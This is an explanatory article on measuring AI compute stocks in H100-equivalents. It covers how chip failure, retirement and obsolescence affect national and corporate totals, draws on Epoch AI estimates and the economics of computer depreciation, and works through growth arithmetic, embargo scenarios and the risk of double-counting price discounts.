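# How chip obsolescence changes the size of national and corporate AI compute stocks

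## What a compute stock is and how a chip can lose its place in it

An AI compute stock is the combined computing power of the AI chips that a country or company holds. Researchers and officials use these totals to rank countries and companies, but the totals include both old and new chips. A working Nvidia A100, the company's leading AI chip of 2020, performs as many operations per second today as it did when new. In that sense, a country with 100,000 working A100s still has all the computing power it bought. Yet many people would say that this country has less compute every year. Whether they are right depends on what the total should measure and what has happened to the chips.

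### What the chips do

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do many calculations in parallel. Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, originally built to draw images on a screen) are the best known, and Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same job. The design suits AI because an AI model's core operations are multiplications of matrices and vectors, and a GPU can do many of these at once (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*).

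Developers use accelerators for training and inference. Training creates a model. Thousands of chips work together for weeks, running data through the model and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that make it up. Inference is running the finished model to answer someone's request. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, explains in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that different chip capabilities limit the two uses. Calculation speed usually limits training. Inference has two steps. During "prefill", the chip processes the user's whole input, and calculation speed is again the usual limit. During "decode", the chip produces the answer piece by piece and has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each piece. The arithmetic units are then idle much of the time, and the speed of decode depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at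 which the chip can read its own memory.

### The H100-equivalent

Chipmakers advertise peak operations per second, the rate at which a chip could perform additions and multiplications with every arithmetic unit busy. Real work rarely reaches that rate. Nvidia's figures assume a boosted clock speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that a chip can hold this speed only for a limited time before it overheats.

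The peak also depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed but makes the results somewhat less accurate. Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100, its 2022 flagship, at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure applies only to "sparse" data, in which half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. For ordinary "dense" data, the peak is half that, 1,979 trillion.

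To add unlike chips together, the research institute Epoch AI converts them all into H100s. The method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is to take a chip's dense 8-bit peak, divide it by the H100's, and multiply by the number of chips:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion)

Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and 8-bit numbers because they are now common in both inference and training at the major labs. An A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about 0.32 times the H100's 1,979 trillion. The 100,000 A100s in the opening example therefore equal about 31,500 H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI applies the same ratio in its quarterly sales records, converting 147,645 A100s sold in early 2022 to 46,554 H100e.

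For some chips, even the specification is uncertain. Published speeds for Huawei's Ascend 910B, a Chinese accelerator, range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) doubles those figures to get 8-bit speeds and uses the full range in its model, so one 910B counts as 0.28 to 0.40 of an H100. The conversion also ignores memory, which matters a good deal for some chips.

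The chips that come up most often in arguments about older hardware are all Nvidia's:

| Chip | Year | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | H100e per chip | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (W) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 624 | 0.32 | 80 | 2.0 | 400 | 4,992 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 80 | 3.35 | 700 | 15,832 |
| H800 | 2023 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 80 | 3.35 | 700 | 15,832 |
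| H20 | 2024 | 296 | 0.15 | 96 | 4.0 | 400 | 2,368 |
| H200 | 2024 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 141 | 4.8 | 700 | 15,832 |
| B200 | 2024 | 4,500 | 2.27 | 180 | 8.0 | 1,000 | 36,000 |
| B300 | 2025 | 4,500 | 2.27 | 270 | 8.0 | 1,100 | 56,000 |

The A100 row describes the 80 GB version, and its memory and power figures come from the *H100 white paper*. The years for the H800 and H20 are those of their first sales in Epoch AI's records. The H20's memory figures, the memory sizes of the H200 and B200, and the B200's power rating are commonly quoted figures. Power ratings are for the chip alone; in a data center, servers, networking and cooling roughly double the power drawn per chip.

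Two of the seven chips exist because of American export rules. The H800 is an H100 with slower links to other chips and weaker high-precision arithmetic, and the H20 is a much slower chip made for sale in China. The last column gives total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in those rules. TPP is a chip's peak dense operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, using whichever format gives the highest result. For an H100 that is 1,979 times 8. A B300 reaches its highest value with 4-bit numbers, at 14,000 times 4, so it has a higher TPP than the B200, even though the two are equal in H100-equivalents.

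Memory bandwidth has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. Between the A100 and the B300, 8-bit speed rose about sevenfold and memory bandwidth fourfold. An old chip is therefore less far behind on work limited by memory bandwidth, and a single conversion rate cannot reflect that.

### Stock and flow

Chip sales are a flow, measured in chips per quarter, and the compute stock is what accumulates from those sales. There is no public register of the world's accelerators, so analysts estimate the stock from sellers' financial accounts. For Nvidia, You et al. split reported revenue among chip models using the company's remarks to investors, divide by estimated prices to get the number of chips, and convert those numbers to H100-equivalents. In most of the resulting 90% confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

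Epoch AI's estimate is close to an installed stock, meaning the total, in H100-equivalents, of all accelerators delivered to a holder and not known to be retired. Epoch AI does not explicitly deduct chips that have since gone out of use. It reasons that hardware generally lasts several years and that sales have grown so fast that older chips hardly affect the total.

Not all delivered chips are running, either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to go from sale to operation, about 16 million H100e were operating by then; if they take six months, about 12 million were. The other 4 to 8 million H100e were the newest chips, so age was not the reason they were idle.

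According to the same analysis, the world stock tripled during 2025, so two-thirds of the computing power sold by the end of that year was less than a year old, counting from the date of sale. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales had always grown 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's cohort (all the chips delivered in one period) would make up 60% of all the computing power ever sold, the cohort before it 24%, the one before that about 10%, and everything older about 6%.

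Because of those proportions, people can disagree strongly about how to count old chips and still arrive at similar world totals. Excluding every chip more than two years old lowers the total by only 16%. But if a holder has received no new chips for two years, all of its chips fall into that older group, and the estimate of its stock depends mostly on how heavily old chips are discounted. The same discount can have little effect on the estimate for a fast-growing American cloud company but greatly reduce the estimate for a buyer under an embargo.

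### Whose stock it is

"China's compute" or "OpenAI's compute" can mean the chips the holder owns, the chips on its territory or premises, or the chips it uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by owner, so rented chips count toward the cloud company that rents them out. By this measure OpenAI and Anthropic have very little compute, although OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. Google owned around five million H100e, a quarter of the world total, and rented a large share of them to outside customers.

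Assigning chips to countries raises the same difficulty. If an American cloud company leases a data center in Malaysia to a Chinese developer, the chips are American by ownership, Malaysian by location and Chinese by use. Epoch AI's ownership data has a category for companies based in China, but it leaves out smuggled chips and does not record where the chips are. A separate dataset, listed among Epoch AI's *AI chips* pages, uses customs records to track location. By its count, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers only large installations, gives about 75% for the United States and 15% for China. Neither pair of figures shows who uses the chips, since customers can rent them from anywhere. Epoch AI notes that current American rules generally allow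 Chinese customers to rent chips abroad, with some restrictions on users and purposes.

The distinction between owning and renting chips matters for aging because the owner decides when to retire an old chip. A developer that rents can move to newer hardware when its contract ends, which makes the compute it uses newer without any chips being shut down. The cloud company still owns the old chips and can rent them to another customer.

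### Failure, retirement and obsolescence

A chip fails when a fault takes it out of service for good. If 5,000 of the 100,000 A100s in the earlier example fail, the stock drops from 31,500 H100e to about 30,000. Crashes that a restart fixes and memory errors that the hardware corrects by itself do not count as failures.

If the owner instead unplugs 20,000 working A100s to free their electricity for newer chips, this counts as retirement and reduces the owner's stock by 6,300 H100e. The loss may not be permanent, because a chip in a warehouse can go back into a rack. Selling a chip also counts as retirement for the seller, but it adds the same amount to the buyer's stock, so the world's stock stays the same. A sale changes national totals only if the chip crosses a border.

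A chip becomes obsolete when better chips reduce its value, even though it still works and remains in the stock. In 2020 the A100 was Nvidia's best chip. At 8-bit work, it had 32% of the speed of the best Nvidia chip of 2022, the H100, and 14% of the speed of the best of 2025, the B300. Each A100 still counted as 0.32 H100-equivalents throughout, because the H100 is a fixed unit. A total in H100-equivalents can therefore reflect failures and retirements, if someone reports them, but including obsolescence requires a separate discount.

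Obsolescence visibly affects how people use a chip. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, with individual designs ranging from 2.3 to 4.5 years. After that, the chips remain in wide use for less demanding jobs. Obsolescence is also a common reason for retiring chips, since an owner short of electricity or floor space has reason to replace a slow chip with a fast one, and this makes obsolescence and retirement easy to confuse. Either can happen without the other, because a company with spare power may run obsolete chips for years and a bankrupt company may switch off new ones.

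A fourth process, accounting depreciation, reduces a chip's value on a company's books. The company spreads the purchase price over the number of years it expects to use the chip. Suppose two companies each pay $25,000 for an H100, and one assumes a life of four years and the other six. After three years of equal yearly write-downs, the chip's book value is $6,250 at the first company and $12,500 at the second, even though both chips run at the same speed. The schedule is a forecast made at the time of purchase, and it may prove accurate, but a book value of zero does not mean that a chip has failed, been switched off, or lost its resale value.

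Almost everyone would leave a dead chip out of the count, but people disagree about how much to discount older chips that still work. The effective stock is the installed stock after this discount. One view is that a working chip should count in full because it can do as much work as it ever could. Another is that older chips should be marked down to what they are now worth, given what newer chips can do for the same money and electricity. A third is that the holder's own total has not shrunk, and only its standing relative to other holders has declined, because they keep adding better chips.

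## The view that working chips should count in full

The simplest way to measure a compute stock is to add up the rated speeds of all the chips the holder has received, leaving out at most those that have failed. By this method, an A100 that entered service in 2021 still adds 0.32 H100e to the total in 2026.

The best argument for this method is that computing power is a physical quantity. Training a model takes a certain number of operations, and a cluster of A100s running the same software needs as many days to perform them in 2026 as it did in 2021, even though Nvidia has since released faster chips. Anyone estimating whether a country could train a particular model, or how many requests its data centers could answer in a day, needs to know how many operations its chips can perform. The resale price of those chips doesn't affect either estimate.

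An old chip's useful output may even rise. Analysts at the research firm Alpine Macro think fears about chip depreciation are overstated, partly because the software advances that accompany new chips can also help older ones (Fortune, 2025). The fears come in large part from Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, who estimates that large technology companies will understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. If he is right, the companies will have earned less than they reported, but their chips will still perform the same number of operations.

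Another argument for counting working chips in full is that retirements are hard to measure. Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter, but nobody publishes a list of the chips that owners have switched off, and Epoch AI found that clusters going offline are harder to track than new ones. An analyst who deducts old chips therefore has to assume a lifespan, and the estimates that Epoch AI collected range from three years to more than nine. A total with no deduction needs no such assumption, and it gives an upper limit on how many of the delivered chips still work.

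### What Epoch AI leaves out

Epoch AI's chip sales data also counts chips in full, and it doesn't subtract the ones that have failed. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a chip probably lasts three to six years, and some chips from 2022 may already be out of service. Epoch AI keeps them in the total for simplicity. Its data starts in 2022 for Nvidia and later for most other chipmakers, mainly because Epoch AI has less information about earlier years. Older chips would add little to the total because the stock has grown so fast.

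The simplification adds little error compared with the other errors in the count. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation of the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell chips (the generation of the B200 and B300), not counting sales to China. Epoch AI's model, which uses revenue and prices, estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, about 15% too low.

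Uncertain prices alone can produce errors of this size. Epoch AI estimates that the average Hopper chip cost between $25,000 and $32,000 in 2024. At the lower price, $100 billion of revenue corresponds to 4 million chips, and at the higher price to 3.1 million. The evidence is thinner for companies that design chips for their own use. Epoch AI is least confident about Amazon's Trainium, for which its central estimates rest on indirect evidence and a few analysts. Deducting 2% or 3% for dead chips would make such a total look more exact without making it noticeably more accurate.

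### The arithmetic of a growing stock

How large the deduction should be depends mostly on growth. Suppose that the total computing power ever delivered grows by a factor *g* every year. One year ago the total was 1/*g* of today's, two years ago it was 1/*g*², and *T* years ago it was *g*^−T. Everything delivered by that date is now at least *T* years old, and everything delivered since is younger. Therefore:

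share of the total more than *T* years old = *g*^−T

If *g* is 2.5 and *T* is four years, the share is 1/39, or about 2.6%. An analyst could count these chips in full, at half their speed or not at all, and the total would change by less than 3%. Failure, retirement and obsolescence together cannot remove more than 2.6% of the total if they affect only chips more than four years old.

The value of 2.5 is the yearly growth in quarterly sales of computing power since 2024, which Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* on October 29, 2026. The formula requires the growth of the accumulated total instead. The two growth rates are equal if sales have grown at a constant rate for long enough, because each year's sales are then the same multiple of everything sold before.

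Sales have not grown that steadily. They surged in 2023. Epoch AI put average growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year in an earlier analysis that called the effect of depreciation negligible. After a surge, the total keeps growing faster than sales for a while, because each year's sales are large compared with the small earlier total. In 2025 the total tripled, although newly installed computing power grew only 2.7-fold, by Epoch AI's estimate. The gap has since narrowed. Epoch AI's November 2026 analysis puts the growth of computing capacity over a year at 2.6-fold.

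The surge made old chips an even smaller share of the total than the formula implies. Epoch AI's quarterly records for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100e, or 8% of the roughly 20 million sold by the end of 2025. Steady 2.5-fold annual growth would have produced twice that share. The records omit chips sold before 2022, but including them would raise the share only to about 9%, because Epoch AI's separate estimate of installed Nvidia chips implies about 330,000 H100e at the end of 2021. If the total has grown another 2.5-fold during 2026, to about 50 million H100e, all the chips sold before 2024 now make up about 4% of it.

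This reasoning does not cover discounts that start on the day of delivery. If an analyst marks every chip down by 30% a year, the world total falls by about 28% even with 2.5-fold growth, because the markdown applies to the young chips that make up most of the stock. A defender of the full count therefore needs the physical argument as well as the arithmetic, since growth makes the oldest chips unimportant to the total but doesn't justify counting a one-year-old chip at full speed.

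### An estimate with a deduction for failures

In 2025, before it built its chip sales data, Epoch AI estimated the world's installed Nvidia computing power by a different route and subtracted failures explicitly. The calculation had five steps:

1. Epoch AI took its database of large AI clusters and counted how many chips of each model began operating each month. When an owner replaced the chips in a cluster, the old ones left the count.
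2. It multiplied these numbers by prices, starting from each chip's list price and lowering it by 30% a year. This gave the amount that the owners of known clusters had spent.
3. It compared that amount with Nvidia's data center revenue, about 80% of which comes from accelerators and the rest from networking equipment. It moved the revenue forward three months to allow for the time between sale and operation. Known clusters accounted for only about a fifth of the spending, so Epoch AI scaled the numbers up, on the assumption that the unknown clusters contained the same mix of chips.
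4. It multiplied the number of chips of each model by the model's peak speed on dense 16-bit numbers and added up the results.
5. It subtracted the chips that should have failed by then, assuming that lifespans follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years.

The falling prices in the second step affect only how many chips a given amount of revenue represents. Every chip that remains after the fifth step counts at its full speed, no matter how cheap it has become.

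The mean lifespan of five years is roughly the geometric mean of three and nine years, the lifespans implied by two failure records. Some of the faults in those records were not permanent. On this curve, 2% of the chips in a cohort fail within two years, 9% within three, 25% within four and half within five.

Epoch AI estimated a total of about 4 million H100e at the end of 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 3.6 to 4.8 million. The total had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

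Epoch AI then changed its assumptions to see how much the result depended on them. When it varied the yearly fall in prices between 10% and 40%, the total ranged from 3 to 5 million H100e. Varying the delay between sale and operation from one to six months gave the same range. Leaving out the largest cluster in each quarter made almost no difference. With a mean lifespan of three years the total was about 3 million, and with nine years it was about 4 million. Within these ranges, an error in the lifespan would therefore change the total no more than an error in the price decline or the delay.

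The growth rate stayed between 2.3 and 2.4 in all of these tests. Shorter lifespans make the stock smaller but barely affect its growth rate because, when a stock grows steadily, about the same proportion of its chips has failed by any given year.

The same estimate shows how quickly new purchases can outweigh old ones. At the end of 2022, chips of the A100's generation, called Ampere, supplied 87% of installed Nvidia computing power. Two years later they supplied 21%, even though their combined power had risen slightly, from about 750,000 to 830,000 H100e. Their share fell because Hopper chips had gone from almost nothing to about 3 million H100e.

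Epoch AI also used the growth rate to estimate how much second-hand chips could inflate the total. If a company sells its old chips and they reappear in another cluster, the database may count them twice. If owners sell their chips after three years and the total grows 2.3-fold a year, chips that old make up 1/2.3³ of the total, so double counting can inflate it by at most about a twelfth.

The later sales data suggest that the deduction matters little in practice. The sales records, which deduct nothing, show that about 3.5 million H100e of Nvidia chips were sold between the start of 2022 and September 2024. If installation took three months, these chips would have been running by the end of 2024. Adding the 330,000 H100e from before 2022 gives a total of 3.8 million. Epoch AI's estimate with the deduction was 3.9 million. The full count should have been higher than that estimate, but other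 errors were large enough to make it lower.

### How failures accumulate while purchases grow

An analyst who knows the survival curve, meaning the share of a cohort still working at each age, can calculate the surviving stock directly. She multiplies each cohort by the share that should still be working and adds up the results. Under steady growth there is a shortcut. Take only those chips that will last exactly *L* years. The ones that have already failed are those delivered more than *L* years ago, and by the earlier formula they make up *g*^−L of the group. Chips have many different lifespans, so the failed share of the whole stock is an average:

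failed share = average of *g*^−L over all lifespans *L*

For a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the average works out to:

failed share = *g*^−m × e^((*s* ln *g*)² / 2)

If every chip lasted exactly five years, 2.5-fold annual growth would give a failed share of 2.5^−5, or 1.0%. If lifetimes instead averaged five years with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, the share would rise to 2.6%, because early failures come from recent, much larger cohorts and raise the share more than late failures lower it.

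With the 2.3-fold growth in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, the formula gives a failed share of 3.4%. This is small compared with the confidence interval, which runs from about 8% below the central estimate to about 20% above it.

The next table applies the formulas to other growth rates. The last two columns give the failed share for mean lifespans of five and three years, with the same standard deviation of 1.5 years.

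| Yearly growth of the total | More than 2 years old | More than 4 years old | Failed (5-year mean) | Failed (3-year mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 11% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 11% |
| 2.5-fold | 16% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 14% |
| 2-fold | 25% | 6.3% | 5.4% | 20% |
| 1.5-fold | 44% | 20% | 16% | 35% |
| 1.2-fold | 69% | 48% | 42% | 60% |

Epoch AI can ignore failures today because the top rows of the table describe the current market. If growth settled at 1.5-fold a year, dead chips would eventually make up 16% of a count with no deduction, even with five-year lifespans. Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded revenue from Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

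A slowdown would also take several years to affect the share of chips that have failed. The chips from the boom would still be young when the slowdown began, and most would not fail until their fourth, fifth or sixth year.

### When purchases stop

The same survival curve gives very different results for a holder that receives no new chips. Suppose a country receives 100,000 new A100s, equivalent to 31,500 H100e, and an embargo then stops all further deliveries. After three years, 91% of the chips still work, so the country has about 28,700 H100e. After five years, half still work and it has about 15,800 H100e, though a count of deliveries would still show 31,500.

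That example is generous because it starts with new chips. A holder that had been expanding before the embargo would own chips of several ages. If its total had grown 2.5-fold a year, the average chip would be about 13 months old when deliveries stopped, and some of the oldest would be close to failing. The table shows, for each case, how much of the computing power ever delivered still works.

| Years since the embargo began | All chips new at the start | Chips built up during 2.5-fold growth | No embargo, growth continues |
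|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| 1 | over 99% | 94% | 97% |
| 2 | 98% | 86% | 97% |
| 3 | 91% | 71% | 97% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% | 97% |
| 5 | 50% | 28% | 97% |
| 6 | 25% | 12% | 97% |

Chips fail at the same ages in all three columns. In the last column, the holder keeps adding so many new chips that the failed ones never exceed 3% of the total. Without those additions, the full count becomes less accurate every year. For the holder in the middle column, the full count is twice the true figure after four years and about eight times after six.

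No major holder is in exactly this position. Even China, which is subject to American export controls, makes its own chips and obtains some foreign ones. But the comparison also applies to part of a stock, such as all the chips of one model that a country can no longer buy.

The assumed lifespan matters far more for a cut-off holder's stock than for the world's. If chips last three years on average, only 9% of a cohort still works after five years, and if they last nine years, more than 99% does. With 2.5-fold growth, the surviving share of the world's chips is 86% under the first assumption and 99.9% under the second. A threefold error in the lifespan therefore changes the estimate of the world total by only about 15%, but it changes the estimate for the cut-off holder elevenfold.

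## The view that older chips should be discounted for what they are now worth

A full count treats 31,500 H100e of old A100s as equal to 31,500 H100e of new B300s, but the A100s cost more to run. About 3.2 A100s match the peak speed of one H100, and together they draw about 1,270 watts. B300s supply the same speed with about 480 watts. The A100s therefore need 2.6 times as much electricity for each operation, and they also take up more servers and floor space. If customers pay the same for a computation whichever chip performs it, the owner of the old chips keeps less of the money.

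How much less an older chip is worth depends on the price of computing. Suppose electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and customers pay $2 per H100e-hour. An A100 then earns 63 cents an hour, and its electricity, including the share for servers and cooling, costs about 6 cents, a tenth of its earnings. If the price falls to 50 cents per H100e-hour, electricity takes 40% of the A100's earnings but only 15% of a B300's. At 20 cents, the A100 no longer earns enough to pay for its electricity.

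On this view, a chip contributes the value of its output minus the cost of running it, and the price of a used chip is the best available measure of that contribution. Buyers will not pay more for a chip than it is likely to earn, so the price reflects its speed, electricity use, reliability and remaining life together, which no data sheet does.

The evidence on prices is thin. Epoch AI assumed that prices fall 30% a year, which leaves 49% of the original price after two years. It based this on anecdotal reports that A100s and H100s sold for about half their original price two years after release.

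### Wealth stock and productive stock

Economists have long faced the same question with trucks, lathes and office computers. In *Measuring Capital*, a manual for national statisticians, the OECD (2009), an organisation of mostly rich countries, distinguishes three ways to add up machines of different ages:

- The gross stock counts every machine still in service as if it were new.
- The wealth stock, also called the net stock, counts each machine at what it would sell for today.
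- The productive stock counts each machine by how much it can still produce compared with a new one.

A machine's price and its output can fall at very different rates. The OECD gives the example of a six-month-old car that drives as well as a new one but sells for 20% less. In another OECD example, a machine lasts eight years and loses an eighth of its original capacity each year. After four years it can still do half its original work but sells for only 29% of the price of a new one.

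The gap arises because a buyer pays for future income:

price today = income in year 1 ÷ (1 + *r*) + income in year 2 ÷ (1 + *r*)² + …

Here *r* is the yearly return the buyer could earn elsewhere, and income means what is left after paying for labor and inputs such as electricity. Suppose a chip will run for exactly five years and earn $5,000 in its first year, with its income then falling by 30% a year because newer chips push down the price of computing. If *r* is 10%, the chip is worth about $11,200 when new and $7,300 a year later. It has lost 35% of its value without losing any speed, partly because each hour of computing earns less and partly because the chip has one year less to run.

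Economists call a machine that works at full capacity until it fails a "one-hoss shay", after a carriage in a nineteenth-century poem that ran for a hundred years and then fell apart all at once. Karl Whelan, in *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity* (2002), gives the example of a lightbulb that burns at full power for exactly ten years. The bulb loses about 10% of its value each year because it has less time left, but it gives as much light in its tenth year as in its first. The productive stock therefore includes every bulb less than ten years old at full weight, so it is larger than the wealth stock.

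An accelerator is much more like the lightbulb, which works fully until it fails, than like a machine that slowly wears out. Suppose a company buys 100,000 A100s at $10,000 each, their price falls by 30% a year, and none fails for five years. The last column of the table shows the company's H100e total with the price discount applied.

| Age in years | Price compared with new | Wealth stock ($ million) | Productive stock (H100e) | H100e after price discount |
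|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1,000 | 31,500 | 31,500 |
| 1 | 70% | 700 | 31,500 | 22,100 |
| 2 | 49% | 490 | 31,500 | 15,400 |
| 3 | 34% | 343 | 31,500 | 10,800 |
| 4 | 24% | 240 | 31,500 | 7,600 |
| 5 | 17% | 168 | 31,500 | 5,300 |

If half the chips had failed by the fifth year, as Epoch AI's survival curve implies, both stocks would be half as large as in the last row.

A common shortcut is to assume that a machine's efficiency declines by the same percentage every year. Its price then declines at that rate too, and the OECD notes that its wealth stock and productive stock are identical. The price decline in this rule is the gap between an old machine and a new one of the same quality on the same date, so a steady 30% annual fall in A100 prices would not show that the chips were losing 30% of their efficiency each year. The 30% compares an A100's price this year with its price last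 year, and much of that fall may come from cheaper computing in general.

### Counting obsolescence twice

The main objection to a price discount is that H100-equivalents already account for newer chips being faster. An A100 has 14% of the speed of a B300 at 8-bit work. Suppose a used A100 also sells for 14% of the price of a new B300. The two chips then cost the same per H100-equivalent, so the A100 is priced as a smaller amount of the same product. An analyst who counts the A100 as 14% of a B300 because of its speed, and then multiplies by 14% again because of its price, counts it as 2% of a B300.

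Price discounts make sense if the stock is measured as a number of chips or a sum of purchase prices, because neither figure reflects the improvement in newer chips. It is a mistake to apply the discount to a total that already reflects that improvement.

Stephen Oliner (1993), in *Constant-Quality Price Change, Depreciation, and Retirement of Mainframe Computers*, worked out what discount remains after this correction. Oliner treated a computer's price as the product of three terms:

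price = *f*(date) × *g*(features) × *h*(age)

The first term, *f*, is the price of a fixed amount of computing on a given date. It falls as technology improves. The term *g* depends on the computer's speed and memory, and *h* captures everything else that makes older models cheaper. If statisticians have already converted purchases into units of constant quality, *f* and *g* cancel out. The correct weight for a cohort in the wealth stock is then:

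weight = share still in service × *h*(age) ÷ *h*(0)

H100-equivalents are also constant-quality units, though crude ones, because they measure quality only by 8-bit speed. The same formula therefore applies to them, and an analyst has to remove the general fall in the price of computing from second-hand prices before using them to discount older chips.

For accelerators, that fall accounts for nearly the whole 30%. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data center chips doubled every 1.43 years, while their release prices doubled every 5.03 years. Speed grew by 62% a year and price by 15%, so the price of one operation per second fell by about 29% a year. If a used A100 loses 30% of its value in a year, *h* is therefore only about 1%. After five years, the correct wealth weight for the 100,000 A100s is about 95%, which gives 30,000 H100e, compared with 5,300 under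 the uncorrected discount in the table.

The 1% is the difference between two rough numbers and could easily be wrong. If prices fell by 40% a year, the correction would still remove most of the discount, leaving about 15% a year.

The mistake would matter most for a holder that cannot buy new chips. In the earlier example, where an embargo follows 2.5-fold yearly growth, about half of the holder's computing power still works after four years. An uncorrected price discount would put that share at 17%, even before subtracting failures.

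### What happened with mainframes and PCs

American statisticians made a similar mistake with computers. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, took many of its depreciation rates from the economists Charles Hulten and Frank Wykoff, who had estimated them from second-hand prices. They had no computer prices for the office and computing equipment category. According to Oliner, they used prices for typewriters, which lost 27.3% of their value each year.

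Oliner collected second-hand prices for 52 IBM mainframe models from 1970 to 1986. The typical model lost about 29% of its value each year. Controlling for speed and memory reduced the rate to about 16%. The BEA was already measuring computer purchases in constant-quality dollars, but it was depreciating them at close to the faster rate. Oliner estimated that the BEA's wealth stock of office and computing equipment for 1990 was about 21% too low.

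Personal computers lost value even faster. In *How Fast do Personal Computers Depreciate?*, Doms, Dunn and colleagues (2004) analyzed nearly 13,000 second-hand prices and found that a PC lost about half its remaining value each year. Most of the loss came from the price of a new PC of constant quality, which fell by about 33% a year. PCs lost another 22% a year as they aged. Doms and colleagues warned that discounting a constant-quality stock for the general price fall would count that fall twice.

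Wear can't explain the mainframes' remaining loss of value. IBM maintained its machines for a monthly fee that did not depend on a unit's age, so buyers could expect any unit to work like new. Oliner notes that a model 360/30 shipped in 1965 sold for the same price as one shipped in 1967.

Whelan attributes most of the loss in value to computers nearing retirement. A computer needs technicians, software and maintenance, and its owner will stop using it once its output is worth less than this support. One consulting firm estimated that in 1998 companies spent $2.30 on computer staff and consultants for every dollar of hardware. As retirement nears, the machine's price falls because it has fewer profitable years left, but it can do the same work until it is retired. Whelan concludes that even a correctly adjusted wealth stock understates how much computers contribute to production.

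This further weakens the case for price discounts. Removing the double count gives a better estimate of what the chips are worth, but measuring how many operations they can perform requires the productive stock. Even if a discount of 15% a year remained after the correction, that would not mean the chips were doing 15% less work.

### When a discount makes sense

An analyst should stop counting a chip when running it costs more than its output is worth. In the example at the start of this section, an A100 covers its electricity cost as long as an H100e-hour sells for more than about 20 cents. If the price starts at $2 and falls by 30% a year, it reaches 20 cents after about six and a half years. If staff, repairs and space double the running cost, the break-even price rises to about 41 cents and the chip is worth running for only four and a half years. A power shortage could lead owners to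 retire it sooner.

A chip should count in full toward the productive stock until its owner switches it off, and not at all afterward. That date depends on the owner as well as the market. A government that wants computing power for military research may run its chips at a loss, and a company with very cheap electricity can run them longer than its competitors can. A world market price for used chips can't show when either would switch them off.

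A discount also makes sense when peak speed overstates what an old chip can do. Geske, Ramey and Shapiro (2004), in *Why Do Computers Depreciate?*, studied PCs that sold for a third of their original price after two years, although they could still do exactly the same computations. Most of the loss came from cheaper new computers. Obsolescence was the next largest cause, and once Geske and colleagues accounted for it, age had a negligible effect. A PC could become less productive without any hardware fault, because new software would not run on it and it could not exchange files or share networks with newer machines as easily.

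Something similar can happen to an accelerator, for example if new models use number formats that it does not support. Counting an A100 as 0.32 H100e then overstates its usefulness, and reducing the figure would not count anything twice. But the analyst should base the reduction on measured performance rather than on the chip's price. If an A100 takes 50% longer to do a job than its peak speed suggests, it should count as 0.21 H100e for that job.

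Old chips may also sit idle more often. Whelan's model predicts that companies use computers less as they age, because they move staff and other resources to newer machines. Idle time reduces the work the chips do, and records of hours in use would measure that reduction better than prices would.

The wealth stock is the right measure for questions about money. A bank that accepts the five-year-old A100s as collateral needs to know that they would sell for $168 million. Their computing capacity matters to the bank only as far as it affects that price. However, second-hand prices can be misleading for a while after a new product arrives. Oliner found that sellers did not immediately mark down older mainframes to compete with better ones, so the older machines temporarily sold at a premium.

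### Minimum-performance cut-offs

Some estimates exclude chips weaker than a set cut-off. This amounts to discounting those chips entirely while counting all others in full.

Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), which accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, estimates how much "AI-relevant" computing power the world has and will have. It counts only chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,000 and a performance density of at least 4. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, and an H100 scores 19.4. Dean set the limits just below the A100 and says they include roughly any chip at least a quarter as efficient as an H100.

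Every estimate needs some boundary to exclude laptops and other devices whose ordinary processors can also multiply matrices. Dean's boundary also excludes little old hardware. It leaves out the V100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2017, which has a TPP of 2,000, but according to Epoch AI, the V100's generation supplied only about 2% of installed Nvidia computing power at the end of 2024.

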